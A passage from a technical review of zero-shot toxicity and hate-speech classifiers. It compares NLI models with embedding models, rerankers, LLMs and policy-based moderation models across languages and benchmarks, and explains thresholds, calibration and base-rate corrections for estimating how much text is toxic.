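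Fat’hAlalim and colleagues compare their 80% with 61% for the earlier work by Goldzycher and colleagues. This comparison is misleading, because the 80% is accuracy on one group, while the 61% is macro F1 on all the Arabic cases. The comparison with an OpenAI embedding model is also weaker than it seems. With its own best hypothesis, that model got 76% for women, immigrants and trans people, which is as good as or better than the NLI model's results for those groups.

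In the study, standardising the words in Arabic texts lowered the NLI model's accuracy by an average of 2.6 points, perhaps because the model had trained on natural sentences. The model missed some hateful texts that used Latin letters and numbers for Arabic sounds, or had spaces between letters to avoid detection. It also wrongly flagged "I don't know many disabled people" in Egyptian dialect, which marks negation differently from Modern Standard Arabic.

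### Everyday swearing in Italian and Spanish

Some errors occur because a word's everyday use differs from its literal meaning. Nozza (2021), in *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, studied this by fine-tuning multilingual BERT on hate speech in one language and testing it in others. The table compares macro F1 after training on English and after training on the test language.

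| Target of hate speech | Test language | Trained on English | Trained on test language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | Italian | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Immigrants | Spanish | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Women | Italian | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Women | Spanish | 0.55 | 0.84 |

The large losses for hate speech against women come mainly from swearing. The Italian exclamation "porca puttana" literally combines "pig" and "slut", but Italians use it much as English speakers use "bloody hell". All 276 tweets with this phrase in Nozza's data were harmless, but the model that had not been trained on Italian labelled them all misogynous.

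When similar expressions are included, that model labelled only 3% of 294 Italian tweets correctly, compared with 99% for a model trained on Italian. In Spanish, where "puta" is both an insult to women and a common exclamation, the figures were 58% and 82%. These expressions occurred in 29% of the Italian test tweets and 78% of the Spanish ones, partly because researchers collected the tweets by keyword search, so the effect on ordinary text would be smaller.

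Nozza concluded that the models interpreted each word literally because the English training data had nothing equivalent. Adding 1% of the labelled Italian training set, or about 25 tweets, to English and Spanish training data raised macro F1 in Italian from 0.44 to 0.66.

It is unclear whether NLI models make the same mistake. They are not trained on hate speech labels, which could teach them that a word like "slut" signals misogyny. But Nozza found a similar loss with XLM-RoBERTa, the network behind XLM-RoBERTa-XNLI, so its pretraining does not prevent the error. Training on XNLI is unlikely to help either, since the dataset consists of translated English sentences and probably contains few Italian or Spanish exclamations. BART-MNLI also tends to flag harmless profanity in English, which is another reason to expect the error in other languages.

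The target rule might remove some of these false positives if the model correctly rejected "This text is about women" for tweets containing "porca puttana". If the model interprets the phrase literally, it may accept that statement, and the rule would fail. Nobody appears to have tested this by running an NLI model on Nozza's 276 tweets, although it would be easy to do. Goldzycher and colleagues used Spanish tweets from the same collection as Nozza but did not report results for tweets with these expressions.

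Classifiers trained in one language can also miss hate speech in another when it depends on local knowledge. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, trained an LLM separately on hate speech in each of 14 languages and tested each version on all 14. The version trained on English had a macro F1 of 0.78 in French, 0.74 in Spanish and 0.69 in German, compared with 0.90 to 0.94 for versions trained on those languages.

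Bokaei and colleagues found in individual examples that explicit abuse transferred best between languages. A model trained on Persian caught a French death wish that included a racial insult. A model trained on Spanish had trouble with a Chinese sentence blaming a historical family for an emperor's ruin, which the researchers interpret as an attack on women. An NLI model would also need historical knowledge to read the sentence that way, and a hypothesis about hate speech does not provide it.

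### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The Arabic study appears to be the only test from 2025 or 2026 of multilingual NLI models on toxic text. Other recent comparisons use different methods. Ghorbanpour and colleagues tested LLMs and supervised classifiers in eight languages. One of their prompts imitates NLI, but an LLM answers it. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) tested only LLMs. *GENDIS* (2026), which collected 9,600 YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, compared an existing toxicity classifier, two supervised methods and four LLMs.

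The Arabic study used constructed test cases, so the most recent results for NLI models on ordinary non-English comments seem to be those from 2023, which come from a fairly small model. There appear to be no published NLI results on Multilingual HateCheck for Dutch, French, German, Mandarin or Polish.

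## Accuracy compared with newer zero-shot models

Embedding models, rerankers and LLMs can also classify text from a label's name or description, without labelled comments. Most of the good ones are newer than the main NLI studies of toxicity. On most of the English toxicity datasets where researchers have compared them, the best LLMs and rerankers are clearly more accurate than any NLI model, though on at least one dataset the LLMs did worse.

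### How the other models classify

An embedding model picks the label whose vector is most similar to the comment's. Its developers train it on millions of pairs of related texts, so that texts with related meanings get similar vectors.

Rerankers come from search engines, where they sort documents by their relevance to a query. To use them as classifiers, Aarab treated the comment as the query and the label sentences as the documents. Qwen3-Reranker, the most accurate of them, is a generative model whose prompt asks whether a document meets the requirements. Its score compares the logits for the words "yes" and "no":

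score = exp(yes) / (exp(yes) + exp(no))

Like an NLI model, it needs a separate forward pass for each label.

For LLMs, Aarab lists the label sentences as lettered options in the prompt and asks for the letter of the best one. The program runs a single forward pass, however many labels there are, and compares the logits for the letters instead of having the LLM write out an answer.

### Toxicity results on BTZSC

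BTZSC, Aarab's benchmark of March 2026, includes four sets of Wikipedia comments. One combines several kinds of toxicity into a single label, and the others are for insults, obscenity and threats. BTZSC also includes short posts, labelled offensive or not, from Social Bias Frames, a collection of statements about social groups. The table gives macro F1 for ten of the 38 models.

| Model | Type | Toxic | Insults | Obscenity | Threats | Offensive posts |
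|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-MNLI | NLI | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| RoBERTa-base | NLI | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| BERT-large | NLI | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| DeBERTa-large | NLI | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| GTE-large | Embedding | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B | Reranker | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | Reranker | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
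| Llama-3.2-3B | LLM | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-4B | LLM | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-Nemo | LLM | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

BART-MNLI, the usual model in the Hugging Face pipeline and in most of the toxicity studies, is one of the weakest models in this comparison. DeBERTa-large, a newer NLI model, is smaller but scores 27 points higher on toxic comments, only 5 points below the best LLM. It trails the LLM by much more on threats and offensive posts.

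Averaged over the four Wikipedia datasets, Mistral-Nemo scores 0.87, Qwen3-Reranker-8B 0.79, DeBERTa-large 0.70 and GTE-large 0.69. Across all 22 datasets, Qwen3-Reranker-8B leads instead with 0.72, followed by Mistral-Nemo (0.67), GTE-large (0.62) and DeBERTa-large (0.60). The LLMs do comparatively worse on emotions and customers' requests, which don't matter for toxicity.

LLMs don't always classify toxic comments better than BART-MNLI. Llama-3.2-3B does slightly worse, while Qwen3-4B, which isn't much larger, does very well. Aarab concludes that for models of this size, design and the quality of instruction training matter more than the number of parameters.

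The benchmark leaves out LLMs with more than about 12 billion parameters, because Aarab was interested in models that can run quickly and cheaply. Its LLMs are all far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the benchmark probably underestimates what LLMs can do, at least for users who can afford a large one.

The comparison may also overstate the accuracy of the models it includes. The Wikipedia comments have been public for years, and Aarab acknowledges that some models may have seen the test datasets in pretraining. LLMs learn from much more web text than DeBERTa, so they are more likely to have been trained on the comments and their labels.

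### Why the NLI models fail on threats

A macro F1 of 0.08 is far worse than a classifier would get by ignoring the text. BART-MNLI labelled only 8% of the comments correctly, but the macro recall that Aarab published, which averages the recall for threats and for other comments, was 0.52. Both figures would make sense if the model found nearly all the threats but recognised only about 4% of the other comments as non-threats. They also imply that only 4% or 5% of the comments are threats.

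The same calculation gives approximate error rates for the other models.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Threats found (%) | Other comments flagged (%) | Flagged comments that are threats (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-MNLI | 8 | 100 | 96 | 4 |
| DeBERTa-large | 57 | 99 | 45 | 10 |
| BERT-large | 75 | 96 | 26 | 14 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 78 | 99 | 23 | 16 |
| Qwen3-4B | 88 | 94 | 12 | 26 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 96 | 90 | 4 | 54 |

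All six models find at least 90% of the threats, but they differ in how many harmless comments they flag. Because real threats are so rare, these false positives greatly lower precision. Even Mistral-Nemo is wrong about nearly half of the comments it flags. A program that labelled every comment harmless would have a macro F1 of about 0.49, higher than the scores of BART-MNLI, RoBERTa-base and DeBERTa-large.

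BART-MNLI seems to have failed in much the same way on the offensive posts. Its macro recall there was 0.50, which means it gave nearly every post the same label. On another rare label from Social Bias Frames, which Aarab describes as sexist content, BART-MNLI scored 0.07 and Mistral-Nemo scored 0.81.

The test procedure may be part of the problem. Aarab used one wording for each dataset and applied the rival-label rule, so a comment counts as a threat whenever that label's entailment logit is slightly higher than its rival's. If the rival sentence fits most comments badly, the model puts nearly all of them in the wrong class. A different wording or a higher threshold might improve some of these scores. The macro F1 figures also don't measure how well a model ranks comments from least to most threatening.

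Still, all the models used the same label sentences, and the LLMs scored much higher. The NLI models' low scores are a good reason not to use one for a rare kind of abuse without checking its results.

### A dataset where the LLMs did worse

To check that the results did not depend on the choice of datasets, Aarab also ran the models on eight datasets from MTEB, a benchmark for embedding models. One of them, ToxicConversations, consists of comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic.

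| Model | Macro F1 on ToxicConversations |
|---|---|
| GTE-large | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.74 |
| DeBERTa-large | 0.72 |
| BART-MNLI | 0.50 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.46 |

DeBERTa-large scored 26 points higher than Qwen3-4B on this dataset, after scoring 5 points lower on the Wikipedia comments. Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 56% on what seems to be an evenly balanced dataset. Its accuracy and precision together imply that it gave roughly nine out of ten comments the same label.

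Aarab does not discuss this reversal. Qwen3-4B can recognise many toxic comments, so the most likely causes are the wording of the options and a different threshold for what counts as toxic. LLMs can therefore fail as suddenly as NLI models. Anyone choosing between DeBERTa-large and a small LLM would benefit from testing both on the comments they need to classify.

### The earlier comparison on eight datasets

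The main comparison before BTZSC, *Respectful or Toxic?* (Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy, 2023), tested two instruction-following models, Flan-T5 and mT0, but no NLI models. Each model was asked to classify texts as "respectful" or "toxic", and its answers were compared with those of Perspective API and a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on each dataset in turn. The table gives macro F1 multiplied by 100.

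| Dataset | mT0 | Flan-T5 | Perspective API | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 54.5 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 91.3 |
| Dynabench | 54.1 | 58.1 | 55.5 | 61.8 |
| Gab Hate Corpus | 56.1 | 61.5 | 62.4 | 59.6 |
| HatEval | 57.8 | 65.4 | 60.8 | 71.0 |
| HateXplain | 56.7 | 67.1 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 74.7 | 79.4 | 87.9 | 90.5 |
| MLMA | 45.0 | 54.4 | 43.9 | 47.5 |
| HSHP | 54.0 | 64.4 | 56.3 | 76.8 |
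| Average | 56.6 | 66.7 | 63.1 | 69.8 |

Flan-T5 beat Perspective API on six datasets and the fine-tuned RoBERTa on three. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues concluded that prompting can match or surpass fine-tuned models. They attribute Flan-T5's success to its earlier training on toxicity detection, which suggests that such knowledge carries over between datasets. mT0 scored over ten points lower on average, and its result may better indicate what a model of that generation could do without such training.

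The researchers also tested BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa without fine-tuning, by comparing the probabilities each model gave to "toxic" and "respectful" as the ending of "This text is …". BERT did best with this pair of words but averaged only 51.8. The researchers had chosen the pair from 25 candidates based on its average score across datasets, and other pairs sometimes did much better. On Davidson's tweets, for example, the large version of RoBERTa scored 55.3 with "positive" and "hateful" but 40.9 with "respectful" and "toxic".

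### More recent LLMs

Later studies usually find that LLMs detect explicit toxicity well but flag too much content. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a 2026 survey, reports that large commercial models agree closely with human moderators on explicit toxicity. Given only a definition in the prompt, these models are often more consistent than crowdworkers, though not always more accurate.

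*TOXIFRENCH* (Delaval, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 1,388 comments from French forums, half of them toxic. GPT-4o-mini classified 87% correctly and GPT-4o 84%. CamemBERT, a French relative of RoBERTa, reached 81% after fine-tuning on the study's training data. Two people who labelled the same sample agreed on about 90% of it, so there was little room for a higher score.

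GPT-4o found 99% of the toxic comments but also flagged 30% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard, a moderation model from Meta, flagged only 3% of the harmless comments but found only 38% of the toxic ones. OpenAI's moderation service classified 77% of all comments correctly. A model designed for moderation isn't necessarily better at classifying toxicity than a general LLM, perhaps because its developers defined harm differently.

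GPT-4o-mini's first place comes with a small caveat, because it was scored partly against its own labels. Delaval and colleagues used it to label the easy harmless comments in their dataset, and a person labelled only the hardest 10%. They argue that this gave it no advantage, since people agreed with its labels on practically all the easy comments they checked.

Adding examples to the prompt helps less reliably than fine-tuning. In the French study, one labelled example raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to 81%, but four examples gave only 79%. Fine-tuning raised it to 86.5%, about the level of GPT-4o-mini. *From Specialization to Generalization* found that a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on many hate speech tasks clearly outperformed the same model with a zero-shot prompt. The fine-tuned model also generally did better on datasets left out of its training.

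Veiled abuse in conversations remains difficult for LLMs. For *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), native speakers annotated nearly 3,000 Reddit comments in six languages. They could see the preceding discussion, and recorded what each comment implied, about whom, and what attitude its writer took. LLMs did reasonably well at this without training examples, but Schouten and colleagues saw a lot of room for improvement. The task involves much more than labelling comments toxic or harmless, so the results don't show how often an LLM would miss veiled abuse altogether.

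### Models that apply a written policy

Since 2025, several developers have released moderation models that take a written policy along with the text to be classified. One of them is gpt-oss-safeguard, whose users can apply a new policy without retraining the model, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*.

NLI models have the same advantage, but a policy can contain much more than a hypothesis. It can specify that counterspeech is allowed, that profanity without a target is harmless, and which groups are protected. Someone using an NLI model needs a separate hypothesis and a handwritten rule for each of these points.

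*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) gives a general form of the method. The program joins an instruction, the policy and the content into one prompt, *q*, and the model estimates the probability of a violation:

score = P(violation | q)

The text breaks the policy if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

Shieldstral, a model with 3 billion parameters from the French company Mistral AI, works much like an NLI classifier, with a question in place of the hypothesis. According to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), it takes the policy, a question and a post, and returns a score. To apply a policy with ten kinds of harm to posts from the social network Bluesky, the researchers asked it ten questions per post, one for each kind. They labelled a post safe if every score was below 0.5, and otherwise chose the label with the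 highest score. Each additional label therefore requires another run.

Other models of this type include Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, which has 4 billion parameters. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes an optional mode in which the model writes out its reasoning and names the categories a text violates before giving a verdict. A moderator can check both, whereas an NLI model provides only a score. Some recent moderation models don't accept a policy. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) classes Qwen3Guard as a model with a built-in policy, and the paper's own model also classifies text without being given one.

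Detailed policies seem to help LLMs. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to research and draft full moderation policies, then gave them to two small LLMs. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, the LLMs consistently did better with these policies than with bare definitions. NLI models, by contrast, mostly get worse with longer hypotheses.

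There is less evidence on these models' overall accuracy. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3% on an internal OpenAI test with multiple policies, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. These figures can't be compared with the accuracies above because the test isn't a simple choice between toxic and harmless. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks. No published test appears to compare NLI models and policy-based models on the same toxic comments.

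### "Universal" NLI classifiers

NLI models have also improved since BART-MNLI, partly because developers now train them on more than NLI data. Laurer, van Atteveldt and colleagues (2023), in *Building Efficient Universal Classifiers with Natural Language Inference*, made up for the shortage of hypotheses like "This text is about topic X" in NLI data by adding examples of this kind:

1. They collected 28 classification datasets on subjects such as sentiment, topics, spam and toxicity, and used software to remove texts that probably had the wrong label.
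2. They kept at most 500 texts per class and 5,000 per dataset, 51,731 in all.
3. They wrote a hypothesis in simple, everyday language for each class.
4. They paired every text with its correct hypothesis, marked "entailed", and with a random wrong one, marked "not entailed".
5. They mixed these pairs with about 885,000 pairs from five NLI datasets and fine-tuned DeBERTa on the result.

Laurer and colleagues trained 28 more models, each with a different dataset left out, to measure how much the additional training tasks help with unfamiliar ones. On the omitted datasets, these models did 9.4% better on average than a model trained only on NLI data. A few scores fell, which the researchers attribute to the additional tasks making the model predict some classes too often or too rarely.

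The training data includes toxic text from at least four sources: Davidson and colleagues' tweets, HateXplain, Social Bias Frames and Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments. The finished model's scores on any of these are therefore in-domain results from a supervised classifier, even if the user runs the model through a "zero-shot" pipeline. None of the five toxicity columns in the BTZSC table would be a fair zero-shot test of this model, because Aarab drew those datasets from the same pool. Aarab avoided models known to have been trained on the benchmark's datasets, and fine-tuned the benchmark's own NLI models, including DeBERTa-large, only on NLI data.

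Leaving out one dataset doesn't guarantee that a test is zero-shot for toxicity. The pool treats insults, obscenity and threats on Wikipedia as separate tasks, so a model that is zero-shot for threats may still have learned about toxicity from the insult labels. Testing the finished model on HateCheck or a new platform would also be a cross-domain test rather than a zero-shot one, and the fair comparison would be with other classifiers trained on toxic text.

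A universal classifier is probably still worth trying before BART-MNLI for someone who wants good labels and doesn't need the method to be strictly zero-shot. Laurer and colleagues expect theirs to work particularly well on tasks similar to its training data, including types of toxicity, but they did not compare it with LLMs.

### Size and speed

The main advantage of an NLI model is that it is small. The table gives each model's number of parameters and the memory needed to store them at two bytes per parameter, the precision Aarab used. Running a model takes somewhat more memory.

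| Model | Parameters | Memory (GB) | Passes per comment with two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large (NLI) | 304 million | 0.6 | 2 |
| GTE-large (embedding) | 434 million | 0.9 | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B (LLM) | 4.0 billion | 8 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 8 billion | 16 | 2 |
| Mistral-Nemo (LLM) | 12.2 billion | 24 | 1 |

Multiplying a model's parameter count by its number of passes gives a rough estimate of the computation it needs. With two labels, Qwen3-4B needs between six and seven times as much as DeBERTa-large, and Mistral-Nemo about 20 times as much. The LLM's longer prompt increases the difference. But DeBERTa-large needs another pass for every label, so with 13 competing labels it would use about as much computation as Qwen3-4B, which needs only one pass. The LLM loses this advantage if the labels can overlap, because a multiple-choice prompt picks only one.

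LLMs that write out their reasoning need far more computation, since they run another pass for every token they generate. *LPG* (2026), which describes a faster moderation model, notes that checking a text properly against every item of a policy takes a lot of reasoning, while moderation systems have to respond quickly. TechInformed reports that gpt-oss-safeguard can also need too much computing power and time to check all content continuously. Its smaller version fits on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory. The larger one has 117 billion parameters, according to Microsoft's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, though only 5.1 billion are active at once.

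NLI models are also slower than some alternatives. When Aarab plotted accuracy against speed, most of the models that did well on both were embedding models. The embedding model GTE-large matches DeBERTa-large on toxic Wikipedia comments and beats it on insults, but is much worse on offensive posts. It needs only one pass per comment, regardless of the number of labels.

### Privacy and repeatability

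An NLI model can run on an ordinary laptop, so users don't have to send private messages or research data to another company. This used to be a strong argument against LLMs, but it now applies only to hosted ones, because users can also download Qwen3-4B, Mistral-Nemo and gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* explains how to run that model locally. The downloadable LLMs still differ from NLI models in the hardware they need.

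Repeatability also depends on who controls the model. A downloaded NLI model gives practically the same logits for the same comment and hypothesis years later. The company behind a hosted model can change it or withdraw it, as Jigsaw is doing with Perspective API.

Hosted LLMs can also label the same text differently on the same day. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) ran GPT-5.1 at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves some randomness in the choice of words, so a borderline tweet could get a different label on a second run. The model also returned only a label for each tweet, without a score, so there was no threshold to adjust afterwards. Aarab's method avoids both problems by comparing the logits for each option, but it requires access to those logits.

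### Where a small NLI model is still reasonable

A small NLI model makes most sense when there are many comments, one or two broad labels and no powerful graphics card. A researcher with several million forum posts on an ordinary university server could use DeBERTa-large to find the posts most likely to be toxic, then have an LLM or a person check them. This keeps costs down, but the second check can't recover toxic posts that the first model misses.

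An NLI model is also a reasonable choice for a study that others need to repeat exactly, if the researchers publish the model, the hypothesis and the decision rule, and check the results against comments they labelled themselves. For rare categories such as threats, or for policies with many exceptions, the evidence favours an LLM.

A user can also combine the two by having an LLM label a training set for a small model. Schouten and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller language model on an LLM's labels, and the smaller model kept much of the LLM's performance with far less computation. The user needs human labels only to check the result, and the finished model doesn't need a separate pass for every hypothesis. If the user can run an LLM on even a few thousand comments, this may be a better use of a small model than zero-shot NLI.

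## Thresholds, base rates and measuring how much text is toxic

Researchers often care more about how much text is toxic than about any one comment. They run a classifier on a million posts, or on a language model's outputs, and report the share it labels toxic. When toxic text is rare, that share can be several times too high or too low even if most individual labels are right.

In *The Constant in HATE*, Tufa, Markov and Vossen (2024) compared three methods on 1,505 Reddit comments in six languages. Native speakers labelled 12.6% of the comments toxic. The published precision and recall imply that a list of offensive and negative words flagged about 40% of them, while Perspective API, with a threshold of 0.75, flagged about 3%. The researchers preferred the word list because they wanted to miss as few toxic discussions as possible. That is a good reason to use the list to find toxic text,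 but not to measure how much text is toxic.

### Published uses of NLI models

Few studies seem to report a share of toxic text measured with BART-MNLI, RoBERTa-MNLI or XLM-RoBERTa-XNLI. The closest work is by Ghilene and colleagues, who recommend the method for labelling datasets on extremist narratives. Judging by their comparison with human labels, a dataset labelled this way would contain many errors.

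*Leveraging Weakly Annotated Data for Hate Speech Detection in Code-Mixed Hinglish* (2024) applied BART-MNLI to comments that mix Hindi and English. The two labels were "MGY", apparently for misogyny, and "NOT". BART was trained on English text, so it probably handles the Hindi poorly. An abbreviation like "MGY" would also make a very poor hypothesis if the researchers entered it unexpanded.

Two other studies used the models in the same way with different labels. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) used BART-MNLI to sort Reddit comments by whether they repeat misinformation, correct it or do neither. The hypotheses began "This text is about", and each comment received the label with the highest entailment probability. People had labelled all 900 comments, so the researchers could measure the errors directly. *Multilingual text categorization and sentiment analysis* used XLM-RoBERTa-XNLI to label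 the sentiment of tweets. It turned on the pipeline's "multi_label" setting, although the default would suit labels that exclude each other.

Most large measurements of toxicity use other classifiers, especially Perspective API. The problems they have run into apply to NLI models too.

### Why 0.5 is an arbitrary threshold

Under the drop-neutral rule, a score of 0.5 means the entailment and contradiction logits are equal. NLI training does not ensure that half of readers would call a text with that score toxic, or that half of the texts with that score are toxic.

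When the scores for overlapping labels must sum to 1, all of them can fall below 0.5. Ghilene and colleagues give the example of a sexist joke that scores 0.43 for "hate", 0.35 for "offensive" and 0.22 for "toxic", the broadest of the three labels.

Another problem is that MNLI has as many entailed pairs as contradicted ones, while most collections have far more harmless comments than toxic ones. Suppose the drop-neutral score is exactly right for a collection that is half toxic. In a collection that is 5% toxic, the odds of toxicity before reading a comment are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so we have to divide the odds implied by every score by 19. A score of 0.5 then means a 5% chance of toxicity, and only a score of 0.95 means an even chance.

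The threshold can matter just as much for an LLM. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) tested GPT-4o, now an old model, on 30,000 harmless comments from the Civil Comments dataset. GPT-4o flagged 18% of them when a toxicity rating of 3 or more counted as toxic, but 1.7% when the cutoff was 4. When asked a direct yes-or-no question, it flagged 7.5%.

An entailment score estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, not how severe it is, so a rise in a forum's average score is not evidence that its insults have become crueller. Perspective API and Detoxify scores have the same limitation. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about US immigration, avoided both tools for this reason and used LLMs to rate severity from 1 to 5.

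### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies. Among texts that score 0.8, for example, 80% should be toxic:

P(toxic | score = s) = s

If this held for every score, the average score of a collection would equal its toxic share. Wu and Resnick (2024) warn against assuming this in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and a classifier may behave differently on text unlike its training data. In one of their simulations, 20% of the items were positive, but averaging a strong classifier's raw scores gave an estimate of 39.7%. After calibration, the estimate was 20.4%.

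There appears to be no published calibration curve for NLI models on toxic text. Aarab's AUROC results don't show whether the models are calibrated, because a model can have a high AUROC without calibrated scores. Published error rates give some indirect evidence. If a model is calibrated, at least half of the texts that score above 0.5 must be toxic. BART-MNLI meets this condition on HateCheck, where 79% of the cases it flags are hateful, but falls far short of it on BTZSC's Wikipedia comments, where very few of the comments it labels as threats are threats.

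BART-MNLI performs acceptably on HateCheck largely because most of the test cases are hateful. If only 5% of the texts were hateful, and its recall and false positive rate stayed the same, about 8% of the texts it flagged would be hateful. A model that looks well calibrated on one collection may therefore be badly calibrated on another.

To calibrate a model, a researcher labels a sample by hand and fits a curve that converts scores into probabilities. A common choice is Platt scaling, a logistic regression of the human labels on the scores:

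probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

Here *s* is the score, and the regression determines *a* and *b*. If *a* is 8 and *b* is −7, a score of 0.5 becomes a probability of 5% and a score of 0.9 becomes 55%. The average of these probabilities over the whole collection estimates its toxic share.

### What happens when 5% of texts are toxic

Suppose a collection has 10,000 comments, of which 500 (5%) are toxic, and a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 20%.

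| | Comments | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 500 | 450 |
| Harmless | 9,500 | 1,900 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,350 |

The classifier flags 23.5% of the comments, almost five times the true share, and only 19% of the flagged comments are toxic. Its accuracy is still 80.5%. Assuming a false positive rate of 20% is not especially pessimistic for an NLI model, since BART-MNLI's was 57.5% on HateCheck, though HateCheck's cases are much harder.

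The error from false positives grows if one flagged text is enough to count against a person or a prompt. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) had language models continue each prompt 25 times and measured how often at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more on Perspective API's scale. For harmless prompts, the result was near or above 50% for all five models tested. If errors were independent, a false positive rate of 2.7% would produce a result of 50% even if no continuation were toxic. Continuations of the same prompt are probably similar, so the real effect would be smaller, but the measure is still very sensitive to false positives.

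Counting toxic users can have the same problem. *Investigating toxicity changes of cross-community redditors from 2 billion posts and comments* used a BERT classifier with 91.27% accuracy and reported that 16.11% of users publish toxic posts. The classifier's 8.73% error rate is more than half that share. If one flagged post is enough to count a user as toxic, people who post often are also more likely to be counted by mistake.

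### Correcting the flagged share

A researcher who knows the error rates can correct for them. The flagged share consists of toxic texts that the classifier found and harmless texts that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

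In the example, this is (0.235 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 5%. But the result depends heavily on the false positive rate. The next table keeps the flagged share at 23.5% and recall at 90%, and changes only the assumed false positive rate.

| Assumed false positive rate (%) | Corrected share (%) |
|---|---|
| 16 | 10.1 |
| 18 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 5.0 |
| 22 | 2.2 |
| 24 | −0.8 |

An error of two points changes the estimate by about half, and an error of four points can make it negative. Recall matters much less. Assuming a recall of 80% instead of 90% raises the estimate only from 5.0% to 5.8%.

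A higher threshold therefore often gives a better measurement, even though it misses more toxic text. If it lowers recall to 60% and the false positive rate to 2%, the classifier flags 4.9% of the comments. A researcher who then puts the false positive rate at 1.8%, a tenth too low, gets a corrected share of 5.3%, compared with 7.6% for the same relative mistake at the lower threshold.

The uncorrected 4.9% is also close to the true share, but only because missed toxic texts and false positives happen to cancel out. If the true share were 1%, the same classifier would flag 2.6% of texts.

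### Reusing error rates on new text

The formula assumes that recall and the false positive rate are the same in the new collection as in the sample used to measure them. Another method assumes that the calibration curve stays the same, so a given score always corresponds to the same chance of toxicity. The two assumptions give different estimates when the toxic share changes.

Suppose the true share of toxic comments in the example rises from 5% to 10% and the classifier's error rates don't change. The classifier then flags 27% of the comments, and the formula correctly gives 10%. A researcher who instead reused the proportions from the first collection, counting 19% of flagged comments and 0.65% of the others as toxic, would get about 5.6% and miss most of the increase.

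Wu and Resnick relate the choice between assuming stable error rates and assuming a stable calibration curve to how the labels arise. Stable error rates are plausible when a writer's opinion determines the words, as when someone recommends a product. A stable calibration curve is more plausible when readers judge the text, as when they rate a review as helpful, though it requires a further assumption about which texts get each score. Toxicity labels seem closer to the second case, because annotators assign them after reading.

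The wrong choice causes far larger errors when the classifier is weak. The table shows Wu and Resnick's simulated results, in percent. The method in the third column differs from the formula above but relies on the same kind of assumption.

| Classifier and what is really stable | True share | Assuming stable error rates | Assuming a stable calibration curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, error rates | 60.0 | 60.2 | 52.6 |
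| Weak, error rates | 60.0 | 60.5 | 23.9 |
| Strong, calibration curve | 59.7 | 63.1 | 58.2 |
| Weak, calibration curve | 33.4 | 98.0 | 33.3 |

Wu and Resnick also applied their approach to YouTube, Twitter and Reddit comments on news topics. They had crowdworkers label comments from August 2021, separately for each platform, and used the labels to calibrate Perspective API. They estimated that 12.93% of the 2022 comments on YouTube were toxic, compared with 9.39% on Twitter and 7.75% on Reddit.

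The *hot speech* project at the University of Michigan's Center for Social Media Responsibility uses a similar procedure to estimate the share of comments that people would call hateful, offensive or toxic. It too relies on Perspective API, so it will need another classifier and a new calibration once Jigsaw shuts the service down.

### Comparing groups and models

Comparisons are more robust than absolute shares, provided that the error rates are the same on both sides. In that case:

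difference in flagged share = (recall − false positive rate) × difference in true share

The original classifier flags 23.5% of comments on a forum where 5% are toxic and 27% on a forum where 10% are toxic. The order is right, but the second forum looks only 15% more toxic than the first when it is twice as toxic.

The comparison fails if the false positive rate is higher in one forum than in another. If the classifier wrongly flags 25% of harmless comments in a third forum, where only 2% of comments are toxic, it flags 26.3% of all comments there. That forum then looks more toxic than the one where 5% of comments are toxic.

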